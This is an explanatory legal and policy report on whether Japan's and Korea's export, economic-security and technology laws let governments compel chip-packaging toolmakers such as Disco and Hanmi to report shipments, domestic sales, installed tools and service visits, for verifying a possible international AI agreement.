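# Legal authority of Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and Austria to make chip-packaging toolmakers report shipments, installed tools and service visits

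## What would toolmakers report, and what makes an order to report lawful?

Chip packaging is the stage of semiconductor manufacture in which factories thin and cut finished wafers, join the resulting chips to one another and mount them for use in a computer. It used to be a cheap last step, but it has become one of the hard steps in making AI processors. Each processor sits beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and each stack consists of memory chips that machines have thinned, aligned and bonded on top of one another. Six companies based in South Korea, Japan, Singapore, the Netherlands and Austria make many of these machines. If states ever agreed to limit AI and wanted to check that nobody was producing AI chips in secret, those companies' sales and service files would be useful. Whether the five governments could lawfully demand the files depends on each country's law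 and on the kind of record.

No such agreement exists. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Two months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) still described verification mechanisms as unevenly developed and in need of more research and testing.

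### Why packaging machines matter

A memory maker grinds its wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, usually while a temporary bond holds each one to a stiffer carrier. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into chips. A thermocompression bonder stacks eight, twelve or sixteen chips, joining each to the one below with heat and pressure. Hybrid bonders, a newer kind, join copper and insulator surfaces directly, which allows denser connections. Further bonding steps put the finished stacks and the processor into one package.

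HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. A Chinese securities report from March 2026 named packaging capacity, ahead of fabrication, as the binding constraint on AI chips, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*. That is an analyst's judgment about one country's industry, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the other evidence. Packaging know-how has already spread. The same Jamestown paper describes a licence, with no expiry date, to use AMD's packaging technology for any customer at plants in China and Malaysia. Such a licence is hard to revoke, but the machines still have to be sold, delivered and repaired.

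Packaging tools also matter because a hidden plant with stockpiled memory and processors would need bonders to join them, but no lithography machine to print circuits onto wafers. Monitoring lithography would miss such a plant. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled seven million Samsung high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips in the month before American restrictions took effect.

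| Company | Main packaging tools | Legal seat | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi Semiconductor | Thermocompression bonders for HBM; saws for finished packages | South Korea | South Korea |
| Hanwha Semitech | Thermocompression bonders; hybrid bonders | South Korea | South Korea |
| Disco | Grinders that thin wafers; saws and lasers that cut them | Japan | Japan |
| ASMPT | Thermocompression and hybrid bonders | Cayman Islands (parent company); head office in Singapore | Singapore |
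| BESI (BE Semiconductor Industries) | Hybrid and thermocompression bonders | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| EV Group | Wafer-to-wafer bonders; machines for temporary bonding and its removal | Austria | Austria |

ASMPT is hard to assign to one jurisdiction because its parent company's legal seat and its head office are in different ones. Most of the six companies in the table also have factories or subsidiaries abroad. Even complete reports from all six would not cover the whole market, since other companies, such as Samsung's subsidiary SEMES, also build bonders.

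### What the draft agreements would track

Early schemes focused on lithography. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggested that countries could detect one another's new chip factories by monitoring the supply chain of lithography equipment. Packaging appeared only as a later step in the chips' chain of custody.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a broader agreement, under which states would notify an international organisation of the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of AI chips "and of the machines that make them". The paper separates three ways of producing chips in secret: under-reporting the output of declared machines, installing undeclared machines in a declared factory, and building an undeclared factory. Toolmakers' records could help detect undeclared machines and factories, because somebody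 sold the equipment in both cases, and the paper lists monitoring purchases and suppliers' sales among its remedies. The records are weak against under-reported output, since the machines are all where they were declared to be. A service log might still help there, if parts wore out faster than the declared production could explain. The paper presents its scheme as proof that methods with nuclear precedents could work, and explicitly not as a policy recommendation.

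By 2025, proposals were treating packaging tools as a separate category. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register of regulated components, with a tier for hybrid bonders, HBM equipment and the machines used for CoWoS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's process for mounting processor and memory together. Mandatory declarations and tamper-resistant transfer records would support the register, and mismatched inventories could trigger penalties. Of the published schemes discussed here, this is the closest to toolmaker reporting. But treaties bind states, and companies generally owe duties only under national law, so Hanmi would have to file declarations once Korean law required them.

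*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text. Its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment includes machines that assemble or package AI chips, and names advanced-packaging equipment. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor chip production, including HBM, and "key inputs". No party could sell or transfer the equipment unless that body authorised and tracked the transfer. Even transfers "within or between Parties" would need unanimous agreement from an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

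The word "within" matters for Korea, as explained below. The same article leaves parties free to trade equipment for advanced chips that are not AI chips, which is a difficulty because a dicing saw can cut both kinds. Scher and colleagues leave the detailed list to an annex, whose drafters would have to decide whether a machine is covered because of what it can do or because of what its buyer says it is for. The article has no provision on servicing.

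Governments have drawn such a line before. In December 2024 the United States added equipment for producing HBM and advanced packaging to the machines it restricts on a country-wide basis, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Equipment controls are uncommon in proposals for international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven, but export controls on chip-factory equipment in only two. They do not treat this gap as pressing, because they think factories that make frontier AI chips are too large and complex to hide today. They expect the gap to widen as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, and tracking the equipment would then strengthen controls on factories. Their analysis is technical and does not cover legal frictions.

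### Four test records

Four specific records make a better test of a statute than a demand for "toolmakers' data", which is too vague to check against the law. They are a better test because they differ in where the recorded event happens and in whether the toolmaker still owns anything involved at that point.

| Record | What produces it | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Export shipment | A tool leaves the toolmaker's country | Serial number, model, buyer, final user, destination site, shipping date, permit number |
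| Home sale | A buyer in the same country takes delivery | Serial number, model, buyer, site, delivery date |
| Installed-tool list | The toolmaker draws up an account of its machines at customers' sites on a given day | Serial number, model, present owner, site, installation date, status (running, idle, moved, scrapped) |
| Service visit | An engineer works on a tool | Serial number, model, site, date, work done, parts fitted |

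The serial number links these records. Suppose a memory plant declares 60 bonders to a treaty body. The toolmaker's shipment and sales records show 72 deliveries to that plant, and its installed-tool list marks four of those as scrapped, which leaves eight machines unaccounted for. If an engineer replaced a heating head on one of the eight last month, the service record gives that machine's address.

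The scheme fails when the toolmaker can no longer track its machine. A plant can resell a used bonder through a broker, or train its own staff to maintain it, and the installed-tool list then shows only the machine's last known location. The list therefore needs to show when each entry was last confirmed.

There is some indirect evidence that companies keep such records. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* breaks down the sales of large equipment makers, including the Dutch lithography company ASML, by whether the Chinese customer was restricted and whether it was state-owned. Sales data evidently exist by customer, but that is little evidence of whether a packaging toolmaker could identify the building where a nine-year-old saw is now.

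Registries are not technically hard to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes one for AI chips that would update the owner and location at each sale, and estimates that governments could design and implement it in under a year. That estimate assumes political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11, and the paper expresses low confidence in most of its figures. Tools should be easier to register than chips, if only because there are far fewer of them.

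### The sale that crosses no border

When Hanmi sends a bonder from its factory in Incheon to a memory plant in Cheongju, it files no customs declaration and applies for no export permit, so no official checks the buyer and a ministry has no permit to which it can attach a reporting duty. An export-control statute may therefore give the government detailed information about Hanmi's shipments to Taiwan or the United States but none about this domestic delivery.

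This is a central case for Korea. Koopmanschap and Barten count three HBM producers worldwide, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and the first two are Korean. Much of the machinery that stacks the world's AI memory can therefore go from factory to customer without leaving the country. The memory may later cross a border and come under export law, but the resulting record covers the memory, not the machine that made it.

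A sale to a well-known plant is harmless in itself, but a record of it provides a baseline. Treaty inspectors cannot tell that a bonder has moved unless they know where it was first installed, and the treaty's other parties would want some assurance that Korea had no undeclared production line of its own.

Export law also gives authorities little information about a tool after delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that American chip controls depend on verifying who uses a product, and for what, after the seller hands it over, but provide no means of doing so. Controls on bonders have the same gap, because the permit file contains the address the exporter gave when applying.

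### Five questions to put to a statute

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* examines the power of American allies to impose chip export controls. The power to make companies report is related but separate, and a government can have broad power to control exports but little to require reports, or the reverse. Five questions help establish what a given law can do.

1. Whom does it cover? A duty on "exporters" catches Disco when it ships abroad and may miss it when it sells in Hiroshima. A duty on "any person" catches both, and perhaps the customer too.
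2. Which goods or transactions does it cover? Many duties apply only to goods on the control list, the official list of items that need a permit to leave the country. A catch-all control extends the permit duty to unlisted goods when their suspected use or user gives cause for concern. Both normally presuppose an export.
3. For what purpose may officials demand information?
4. Is the duty one-off or standing? An answer to one letter gives a snapshot. A treaty body would want to know about next month's deliveries as well.
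5. What does refusal cost? The range runs from nothing, through fines, to prison or the loss of export permits. A small fine may be cheaper for a toolmaker than the anger of its largest customer.

A law can do well on most of these and still be useless for this purpose. Statistics acts, for example, cover manufacturers broadly, require regular returns and penalize companies that don't file, but they commonly forbid officials to use an individual company's return for anything except statistics.

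### Why a power stays tied to its purpose

Officials can make companies disclose their business only under specific powers that legislatures granted for specific purposes, and courts can check whether officials kept to those purposes. Article 3:3 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act forbids an authority to use a decision-making power for any purpose other than the one for which it was granted. Article 18 of the Austrian constitution requires a statutory basis for all public administration. Singapore's courts inherited from English law the rule that a minister must use a discretionary power to further the objects of the Act that grants it. Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Investigations bars officials from abusing an investigation for other purposes, and Japanese statutes commonly let officials demand reports only as far as needed to enforce the Act in question.

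One reason for this is that when a legislature gave officials access to customer lists to stop weapons proliferation, it weighed the intrusion against that benefit, not against the benefits of an AI treaty.

A ministry might have the power to demand whatever information it needs to enforce export controls. If it asks Hanmi where a particular bonder is because it suspects that the Korean buyer sent the machine abroad without a permit, the demand plainly serves export control. The ministry might then ask for a monthly report of all domestic sales so that it can complete Korea's report to a treaty body. Much of the data would be the same, but the purpose would be different, and Hanmi could refuse and argue in court that it had no duty to answer. Officials might reply that a full register of domestic sales helps them spot illegal re-exports. That argument is reasonable for a few sensitive models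 over a limited period, but it weakens as the demand grows and the treaty motive becomes harder to deny.

Some statutes are broader. An Act that lists international peace and security among its purposes, or contains a treaty-performance clause (a provision that lets the government regulate trade to carry out a treaty), may cover reporting for an AI treaty. The other four questions would still need answers. For example, a treaty-performance clause that covers only exports would not authorize an order to report on the bonder in Cheongju.

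Governments can also ask toolmakers to report voluntarily. But toolmakers must often keep the equipment in a customer's plant confidential. A binding order can give them a defence if the customer sues for breach of contract, which a voluntary request probably can't.

### Orders, duties, conditions and inspections

Even when the purpose is lawful, the form of the demand matters. An information order is a binding demand that a named company provide specified information or documents. It suits the installed-tool list, which a company can compile once, by a deadline. If officials sent the same order every month, they would come close to creating a general reporting duty that no legislature had enacted, and a court could well treat the repeated orders as one.

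A standing reporting duty requires a class of companies to report regularly without waiting for a request. The chemical and nuclear treaties rely on such duties. This form suits domestic sales and service visits best, because they happen continually and officials cannot ask about individual ones they do not know of. It is also the form most likely to need new legislation, or at least a published regulation specifying who must report what and when.

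The ministry can attach conditions to a bonder's export permit, such as requiring the exporter to confirm delivery or to report installation and later repairs. Companies tend to comply because they want the next permit. These conditions can apply well into an exported machine's life, but they don't cover machines that never needed a permit.

Officials can test whether a report is true by inspecting tools and files on site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspecting semiconductor plants to establish how many chips they make and of what kind. An inspector at a packaging plant could likewise compare the serial numbers on the bonders with the toolmaker's list. However, the power to enter a building does not by itself include the power to demand monthly reports, and a legislature may grant either without the other. Inspectors also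 cannot copy service records that do not exist, so a law may have to require toolmakers to keep these records as well as hand them over.

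## What can Japan order Disco to report?

Japan's trade ministry can probably already order Disco to report every machine it ships abroad, including machines that need no export permit. It has no comparable power over machines that Disco sells in Japan. For example, officials cannot demand the details of a grinder or dicing saw that Disco builds in Kure and sells to Micron's memory factory in Higashihiroshima, the next city.

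This difference comes from the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, the 1949 law behind most of Japan's export controls. The Act's two aims under Article 1 are the normal development of international transactions, and peace and security "in Japan and the international community" (Japanese Law Translation, *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act*, 1949, a government translation of the text as amended to 2022). An AI treaty would fit the second aim fairly easily. But Article 1 allows only the minimum necessary controls on international transactions, and a sale from Kure to Higashihiroshima is domestic.

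### Are Disco's machines on the control list?

Article 48(1) requires a permit from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) for exports that could interfere with international peace and security. Appended Table 1 of the Export Trade Control Order, a Cabinet Order, lists the goods, and a ministry ordinance adds the technical thresholds. *What Is Japan's Export Trade Control Order?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a company that sells export-control services, explains that rows 1 to 15 of the table cover goods by specification, whatever their destination. Row 16 is the catch-all.

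Rows 1 to 15 probably don't cover Disco's grinders and saws, or bonders. In July 2023 Japan added 23 kinds of chip-making equipment to its controls, all for steps before packaging (cleaning wafers, depositing and etching layers, heat treatment, lithography and mask inspection). Later additions did not cover grinders, saws or bonders either. A March 2025 revision, announced in METI's *「外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令」が閣議決定されました* (2025), added metal 3D printers, cryogenic coolers and certain silicon and germanium materials. The three additions that took effect in February 2026 were peptide synthesisers, certain metal powders and a type of electronic module, according to METI's *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025).

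The answer is only "probably" because whether a tool is on the list depends on its specifications, not its name. For example, row 6 covers some precision machine tools, including grinding machines, though it was written with metal and ceramic parts in mind. METI could settle this by asking Disco, since every regular exporter must appoint someone responsible for checking its goods against the list. The list may also change soon. On October 19, 2026, METI opened public comment on a draft that would revise several rows, including row 7, which covers electronics and chip-making equipment. As of late November, Hamamoto had found no date for the draft's adoption.

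### Does the reporting power cover unlisted machines?

If Disco's machines are unlisted, most of its exports produce no permit file, so METI has to ask for the information. Article 55-8 lets the competent minister ask anyone who has undertaken a transaction or action "to which this Act applies", or any related person, to report on it. The minister may also ask for any other information related to the transaction. All such requests may go only as far as the Act's purpose requires and as a Cabinet Order provides.

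Disco would have a weak argument that the Act does not "apply" to the export of a saw that needs no permit, because the saw falls under the Act's permit requirement and is then exempted from it. Row 16, the catch-all, covers a broad range of industrial goods, so an unlisted saw bound for Taiwan starts out needing a permit under Article 48(1). Article 4 of the Cabinet Order then lifts the requirement, unless the exporter has learned of a weapons-related use or user, or METI has told it to apply for a permit.

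The argument is weaker for South Korea and the other 26 trusted countries that row 16 leaves out, because exporters of unlisted goods to those countries need a permit only if METI notifies them that one is required. But customs officers must still confirm under the Act that an exporter either has the necessary permit or does not need one, so it is hard to argue that exports to Korea fall outside it.

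Under Article 11 of Japanese Law Translation's *Cabinet Order on Export Trade Control* (1949), the minister may collect necessary reports from a person who plans to export goods or has exported them, from the producer of those goods, and from "any other person concerned". The article is not limited to listed goods, and because it covers producers, METI could question Disco even if a trading house had exported the saw. In practice, METI would send Disco a letter. Article 5 of Japanese Law Translation's *Regulations for Export Trade Control* (1949) lets METI send letters of inquiry to exporters and manufacturers, who must reply in writing without delay.

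Article 11 is narrower than Article 55-8 in that it covers only reports necessary to enforce the Act's chapters on foreign trade and exporters' compliance, or the Cabinet Order. It therefore probably doesn't cover a request made only to complete Japan's filing to a treaty body, unless the treaty has already become part of the export rules.

### A standing duty that already exists

METI has used Article 55-8 to require regular reporting, which is the best evidence that the article can support it. Since December 30, 2024, companies have had to report certain planned technology transfers before they sign the contract. METI created this duty by public notice under Article 55-8, according to the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC, 2025), a Tokyo organisation that advises exporters. The notice first covered 15 technologies, including methods of making ceramic capacitors, radio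 filters and copper foil. METI added battery and titanium technologies in June 2025 and scheduled display and endoscope technologies for January 2026.

None of these technologies is on the control list, and CISTEC's *超訳 外為法* (2025), a plain-language guide to the Act, defines the scheme as covering unlisted technologies. The scheme therefore binds a class of companies without individual requests and covers unlisted subject matter, and toolmaker reporting would need both features. METI did not need a new Act from the Diet, Japan's parliament, to create the scheme.

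The scheme would still be hard to copy for grinders, because it covers technology that Japanese companies transfer through particular dealings, such as investment in a foreign company or contract manufacturing abroad. An advisory council had recommended limiting it to certain technologies and types of dealing, to reduce the burden on industry. According to CISTEC's *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2026), the council also said technology should be treated differently from goods because it is hard to control once transferred, whereas the government can tighten exports of goods when a military use comes to light.

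That reasoning applies better to consumables than to machines. If a plant already has forty grinders, blocking one more does little, and an early report may be the government's only chance to learn where the existing ones are. METI would have a reasonable case for a notice limited to the models that thin memory wafers, but a notice covering every Disco shipment to every country would be harder to reconcile with Article 1's "minimum necessary controls".

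The Diet's latest amendment is only weak evidence against a broad reading of Article 55-8. The amending Act, promulgated on June 5, 2026, concerns foreign investment in Japan. According to CISTEC's *外為法改正（対内直接投資管理制度の見直し）* (2026), it gives ministers an express power to demand reports from foreign investors about certain investments that needed no advance notification. It also lets ministers recommend that an investor who refuses to answer sell its shares, and order the sale if the investor ignores the recommendation. Article 55-8 provides for neither step, so the Diet had good reason to add the new power, even though the reporting part might look unnecessary if Article 55-8 already allowed any question about any cross-border deal.

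### What a treaty would change

Article 48(3), Japan's main treaty-performance clause for exports of goods, lets METI require approval for exports as far as necessary for Japan to perform "a treaty or other international agreement that it has concluded". METI need not suspect a weapons use, and it can require approval for any kind of goods and any destination, including Korea.

The government uses this clause routinely. Appended Table 2 of the Export Trade Control Order lists goods that need approval, many because of a treaty: ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol, hazardous waste under the Basel Convention, and mercury under the Minamata Convention. The newest entry Hamamoto describes dates from January 19, 2026, and is based on the London Protocol on marine dumping. It covers carbon dioxide exported for storage under a foreign seabed.

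Japan could implement an AI treaty in the same way. Once Japan had concluded the treaty, the Cabinet would add specified grinders, saws and bonders to Appended Table 2. Disco would then have to apply for approval before each export, and METI could require the application to name the buyer, final user and site. This would also largely solve the purpose problem with Article 11, because follow-up questions about a shipment would help enforce an approval requirement in the Cabinet Order. If a company exported without approval, the person responsible would face up to five years in prison, and the company would face a fine of up to 500 million yen or five times the value of the goods, whichever is greater.

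Japan might not need a formal treaty. The same paragraph covers measures that let Japan "contribute to international efforts towards international peace". The CISTEC guide gives sanctions coordinated with other major countries, including those against Russia, as the usual example. A joint political commitment to track AI chip equipment might qualify, although it would resemble peacetime record-keeping more than a sanction. A third ground is a Cabinet decision that measures are particularly necessary for Japan's own peace and security. This needs no foreign partner, but the government must then seek the Diet's approval, normally within 20 days.

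### Installation reports as a permit condition

Article 67 lets METI attach conditions to a permit or approval. The conditions listed in the CISTEC guide include prior consent to re-export and reports on installation, resale, and how the customer uses and manages the goods. An exporter of listed equipment may therefore already have to tell METI when and where it installed a machine. Article 67(2) limits conditions to the minimum necessary for the permit, which probably rules out lifelong monitoring of an ordinary saw.

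Most Disco exports probably need neither a permit nor an approval today, so they carry no reporting conditions. The government could change that by listing the machines, but the penalty for breaking a condition depends on which paragraph it lists them under. A company that breaks a condition on a permit under Article 48(1) commits a crime. Breaking the same condition on a treaty-based approval under Article 48(3) brings only a civil fine of up to 100,000 yen (less than $1,000). The treaty route therefore gives METI the clearest purpose for requiring an installation report but the weakest penalty if the company doesn't file one.

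### Repairs abroad

Article 25 covers technology and services. Its first paragraph requires a permit to provide listed technology abroad or to a non-resident, but ordinary repairs rarely involve providing technology. According to the CISTEC guide, an engineer who repairs a customer's machine abroad without passing on technical information has not provided any. Teaching the customer how to make the repair does count, but an exemption covers the minimum know-how needed to install, operate and maintain exported goods. Disco's engineers can therefore service machines in Taiwan for years without creating any permit records.

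METI might still be able to require reports on these visits under Article 55-8. Article 25(6) treats the supply of labour to a non-resident as a service transaction, which the government can restrict. METI could also rely on the customer's payment, because Article 55 separately regulates payments between residents and non-residents. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is as strong as the one for exported goods, since no general rule now requires permission for ordinary repairs. Only the first argument would apply to a free repair under warranty, because the customer pays nothing.

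Article 25(6) also contains a treaty-performance clause, under which the government could require permission for specified repairs. METI could then grant a general permission on condition that Disco report its visits each month. The maximum penalty for breaking that condition would again be 100,000 yen. The same paragraph would let the government require permission when Disco itself sells a machine from a warehouse in one foreign country to a plant in another, even though the machine never passes through Japanese customs. Japan's authority is less certain if a foreign subsidiary makes the sale or sends the engineer, because the Act treats the subsidiary as a non-resident.

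Shipments of spare parts can partly substitute for service records. Disco makes the blades and grinding wheels that its machines wear out, and METI can ask about each parcel of them sent from Japan because it is an export. A plant that orders wheels every month is running its grinders. METI could not identify individual machines from the parcels, but it could tell that a supposedly idle site was busy.

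### Inspection and the price of refusal

Article 68 lets METI officials enter the offices and factories of anyone who has carried out a transaction that the Act governs, or of a related person. They may inspect documents and objects and question people, but only as far as necessary to enforce the Act, and not for a criminal investigation. METI could therefore check Disco's answers against the company's shipping files.

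| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing to report, or reporting falsely, under an order based on Article 55-8 | Six months' imprisonment or a fine of 500,000 yen |
| Refusing an inspection | Six months' imprisonment or a fine of 500,000 yen |
| Breaking a condition on a permit under Article 48(1), 25(1) or 25(4) | Three years' imprisonment, a fine of one million yen or three times the value involved (whichever is greater), or both |
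| Breaking a condition on any other permit or approval | Civil fine of 100,000 yen |

The CISTEC guide, which follows the Japanese text as of June 2025, gives the same amounts for both kinds of broken condition and for failures to report under the technology scheme. It also lists those two crimes under the same item numbers as the translation, Article 71, item 9, and Article 70(1), item 35. Some neighbouring offences have different item numbers in the two texts. More item numbers could change when the main part of the 2026 amendment takes effect, which must happen by June 2027.

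A company that fails to report faces the same 500,000 yen fine as a person, which is trivial for Disco. The fine for breaching a permit condition can be much larger. If a permit required Disco to report the installation of a listed machine that cost 80 million yen and Disco did not, the fine could reach 240 million yen.

The 500,000 yen fine also may not apply to every unanswered letter. The offence covers violations of an order "based on Article 55-8". The opening words of the Export Trade Control Order list the articles it is based on and omit Article 55-8, although that wording dates from 1949. Courts read criminal provisions strictly, so METI would be safer invoking Article 55-8 expressly, as it did for the technology scheme.

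Other sanctions probably matter more to Disco than the fine. Article 53(2) lets METI ban a company from importing and exporting for up to a year if it violates the Act, or an order under it, in connection with imports or exports. Refusing to answer a lawful question about an export seems to count as such a violation. METI can also issue a public warning or withdraw bulk permits, which let a company make many exports without applying each time. Disco earns most of its revenue abroad, so even a short ban would cost it far more than any fine for refusing to answer.

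### Sales inside Japan

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act gives METI little authority over the grinder in Higashihiroshima. Micron's Japanese company belongs to an American group, but it is a resident under Article 6, as Disco is, so the sale between them is domestic.

METI could look for an international connection. If the American parent paid Disco's invoice, the Act would apply to the payment, and Article 55-8 would let METI ask for related information. If the plant later sold the grinder abroad, METI could question Disco as its producer. But a register built this way would be no use as a baseline, because it would include only machines that a foreigner had paid for or that had already left the country.

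The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 is more promising because it applies whether or not goods cross a border. The Diet passed it partly to protect supplies of essential goods, and the government designated semiconductors as one of these in December 2022. Article 48 lets ministers survey companies that make, import or sell goods their ministries oversee about production, sales, procurement and stocks. METI oversees machinery makers, so it could send Disco a questionnaire about domestic sales of grinders.

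Disco would have to try to answer a survey, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to. The survey power also supports the Act's chapter on securing supplies, so METI could reasonably use it to find out how far Japanese memory plants depend on one supplier's grinders. METI would struggle to explain why it needed serial numbers and street addresses for that purpose, and the listed subjects do not include repairs. Companies that accept support under the Act have a firmer duty to report. Once a minister has approved a company's plan to secure supplies, the company must report on its progress every year. Those reports cover the supported investment, not the company's customers.

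The government's late-2025 plans for revising this Act centred on overseas projects, services such as laying undersea cables, and medical care. Even if a revision made survey answers compulsory, the Act's purpose would still be supply policy, which does not include preparing a treaty declaration.

### Verdict on the four records

METI's power to obtain records differs sharply by type of record. The table covers only that power, not whether METI may pass the records to a treaty body. Article 69-4 offers little help with passing them on because it concerns foreign authorities that screen investment.

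| Record | Can METI compel it today? | Where the power runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Export shipment | Probably yes, for listed and unlisted machines, on request; a standing duty by public notice is plausible | METI needs an export-control reason until a treaty enters the Cabinet Order |
| Home sale | No; it can only send a survey that carries no penalty | Neither Act gives METI a binding power over ordinary domestic sales |
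| Installed-tool list | In part: a one-off list of machines exported from Japan, as far as Disco knows where they are | The link to the original export weakens with age, and machines in Japan are missing |
| Service visit | Arguable for paid visits abroad by Disco's own engineers; no for visits in Japan | Ordinary repairs need no permit, and METI has no clear power to make Disco keep a log |

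## What can Korea order Hanmi and Hanwha to report?

Korea's powers are nearly the reverse of Japan's. Its trade ministry can order some companies to report domestic sales and fine them if they don't. But it has little power to ask about exports that need no permit, and the bonders that Hanmi and Hanwha Semitech sell probably don't need one.

Three statutes let Korea's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (MOTIR) demand information. Most English translations of its statutes still use the name it had until October 2025, the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy. The *Foreign Trade Act* (2016) governs exports. The *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is meant to stop valuable know-how from leaking. The *Act on Special Measures* (2022) supports and protects "national high-tech strategic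 industries", including semiconductors.

| Statute | Who must answer | About what | Maximum fine for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Trade Act, Article 48 | Holders of export permits, and anyone who exported or tried to export without a required permit | The buyer, the end user, the intended use and the shipment | 20 million won (about $14,000) |
| Industrial technology protection act, Article 17 | Companies and institutions that hold industrial technology, and related organisations | How they protect and manage that technology | 10 million won |
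| Strategic industries act, Article 45 | "Relevant" companies and organisations, including strategic industries | Their business affairs, if necessary for supervision | 10 million won |

The National Assembly has amended all three since these translations, so an official drafting an order would need the current Korean text. For example, Chambers' *International Trade 2026* (2025), a legal guide, cites Article 19-3 for catch-all rules that the older translation has in Article 19(3). Article 48 may have a new number too.

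### Separate lists for machines and know-how

Korea could control a bonder itself if MOTIR lists it as a "strategic item". It could also control the know-how behind the bonder as a "national core technology" or a "national strategic technology".

The machine is probably not a strategic item. On July 13, 2026, MOTIR proposed a revision of the list, planned to take effect on September 1. BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes new entries for machines that grow crystalline silicon layers, print circuits or deposit films, and for the pellicles that protect lithography masks. None of these machines thins, cuts or joins chips. A February 2025 revision added 21 items, such as quantum computers and 3D printing equipment. As in Japan, an unusually precise bonder could still match an entry written for another machine. Hanmi can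 apply for a ruling, which MOTIR must give within 15 days unless it needs outside experts.

The know-how is harder to classify. In December 2025 Chambers counted 11 semiconductor categories among the core technologies and eight among the strategic technologies. MOTIR's first list of strategic technologies, from November 2022, included the stacking and assembly of advanced DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM. That describes what SK Hynix does with a bonder, but it doesn't clearly describe how Hanmi designs one. Hanmi can ask the minister whether its designs qualify, and the minister can advise it to ask, but the strategic industries act doesn't let the minister require it to.

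Even if Hanmi's designs qualified, the company could probably still export a finished bonder without approval under either technology law. The industrial technology protection act defines its subject as "methods and technological information". Selling Hanmi's drawings to a foreign company would be an export of technology, but a machine that embodies the design is much harder to fit within that definition.

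### Export reports depend on a permit

Article 48 of the Foreign Trade Act lets MOTIR demand a report from a company that holds an export permit for a controlled item, or that exported or tried to export one without the required permit. Neither applies when Hanmi ships a bonder that is not on the control list to Micron in Taiwan, so Hanmi could lawfully decline to answer. Japan's METI could probably question Disco about a similar shipment.

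The Korean catch-all control would rarely help. An exporter of unlisted goods needs a "situational permission" if it knows or suspects that the buyer will use them for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The Act's warning signs include an end user who declines installation, maintenance or training, which would fit a hidden packaging plant. But the exporter must still suspect a weapons use, and making HBM for AI processors does not count as a weapons use.

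MOTIR can also require situational permission for specified goods going to particular countries. The number of items on its list for Russia rose from 57 in 2022 to 1,402 in 2026, according to Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). So the ministry can extend this catch-all control quickly, but it did so for Russia because of a war and would need a different reason to cover memory plants in Taiwan or the United States.

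MOTIR could use customs records to learn roughly how many machines Hanmi ships, and to whom, without ordering Hanmi to report. Exporters file customs declarations whether or not they need a permit. To help MOTIR build data systems for handling trade, Article 15 of the Foreign Trade Act lets it request customs records from other agencies, which must cooperate. A declaration identifies the goods and the buyer, but it need not give a machine's serial number or the building where it will be installed.

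### What MOTIR would gain by listing bonders

If bonders became strategic items, Article 48 would cover most of the fields in an export record, including the importing country and the name, address, main clients and intended use of both importer and end user. MOTIR can add other matters by public notice, and could use this power to ask for serial numbers and delivery dates. Its officials could also inspect the exporter's books, factory and warehouse.

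Korean export law already includes a small standing reporting duty. MOTIR can designate capable companies as "self-compliance traders" and let them run some export checks themselves. In return, they must report on the strategic items they export.

The 2026 draft would help MOTIR follow machines after delivery. Under its new Article 18-3, a company that receives a customer's request for consent to resell or re-export a strategic item would have to consult the licensing authority first. MOTIR would then learn of a planned resale before the bonder moved, if the customer asked for consent. BKL notes that exporters already accept these duties in a signed undertaking, so the draft would mainly change their legal form. Permit records are less useful for old machines, because traders have to keep them for only five years.

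MOTIR could also make installation reports a condition of the permit. Korea's General Act on Public Administration lets agencies attach conditions to permits that they have discretion to refuse. According to Chambers, an exporter who violates the terms of a permit faces up to five years in prison or a fine of three times the value of the goods. The maximum penalty for ignoring an order under Article 48 is 20 million won. To find out where bonders are installed, MOTIR would do better to require reports in the permit than to ask for them afterwards.

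The heavier penalties may deter less than they seem to. Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026) reviewed recent cases and found that courts frequently impose suspended sentences or fines even for large unlicensed exports. But enforcement is growing. Yoon & Yang report that the customs service detected trade-security violations worth 770.3 billion won between January and May 2026, more than in all of 2025. Illegal exports of strategic items accounted for 243 billion won of that total. An exporter caught without a permit can also lose the right to export strategic items for up to three years. Losing that right would worry Hanmi far more than the fine, but it is a penalty for unlicensed exports, not for failing to answer a letter.

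Article 19 requires MOTIR to follow the principles of international export control regimes and to consult other agencies, so it could not list bonders just to get the data. Listing them would be easier if other countries with toolmakers did so at the same time.

### What a treaty would change in trade law

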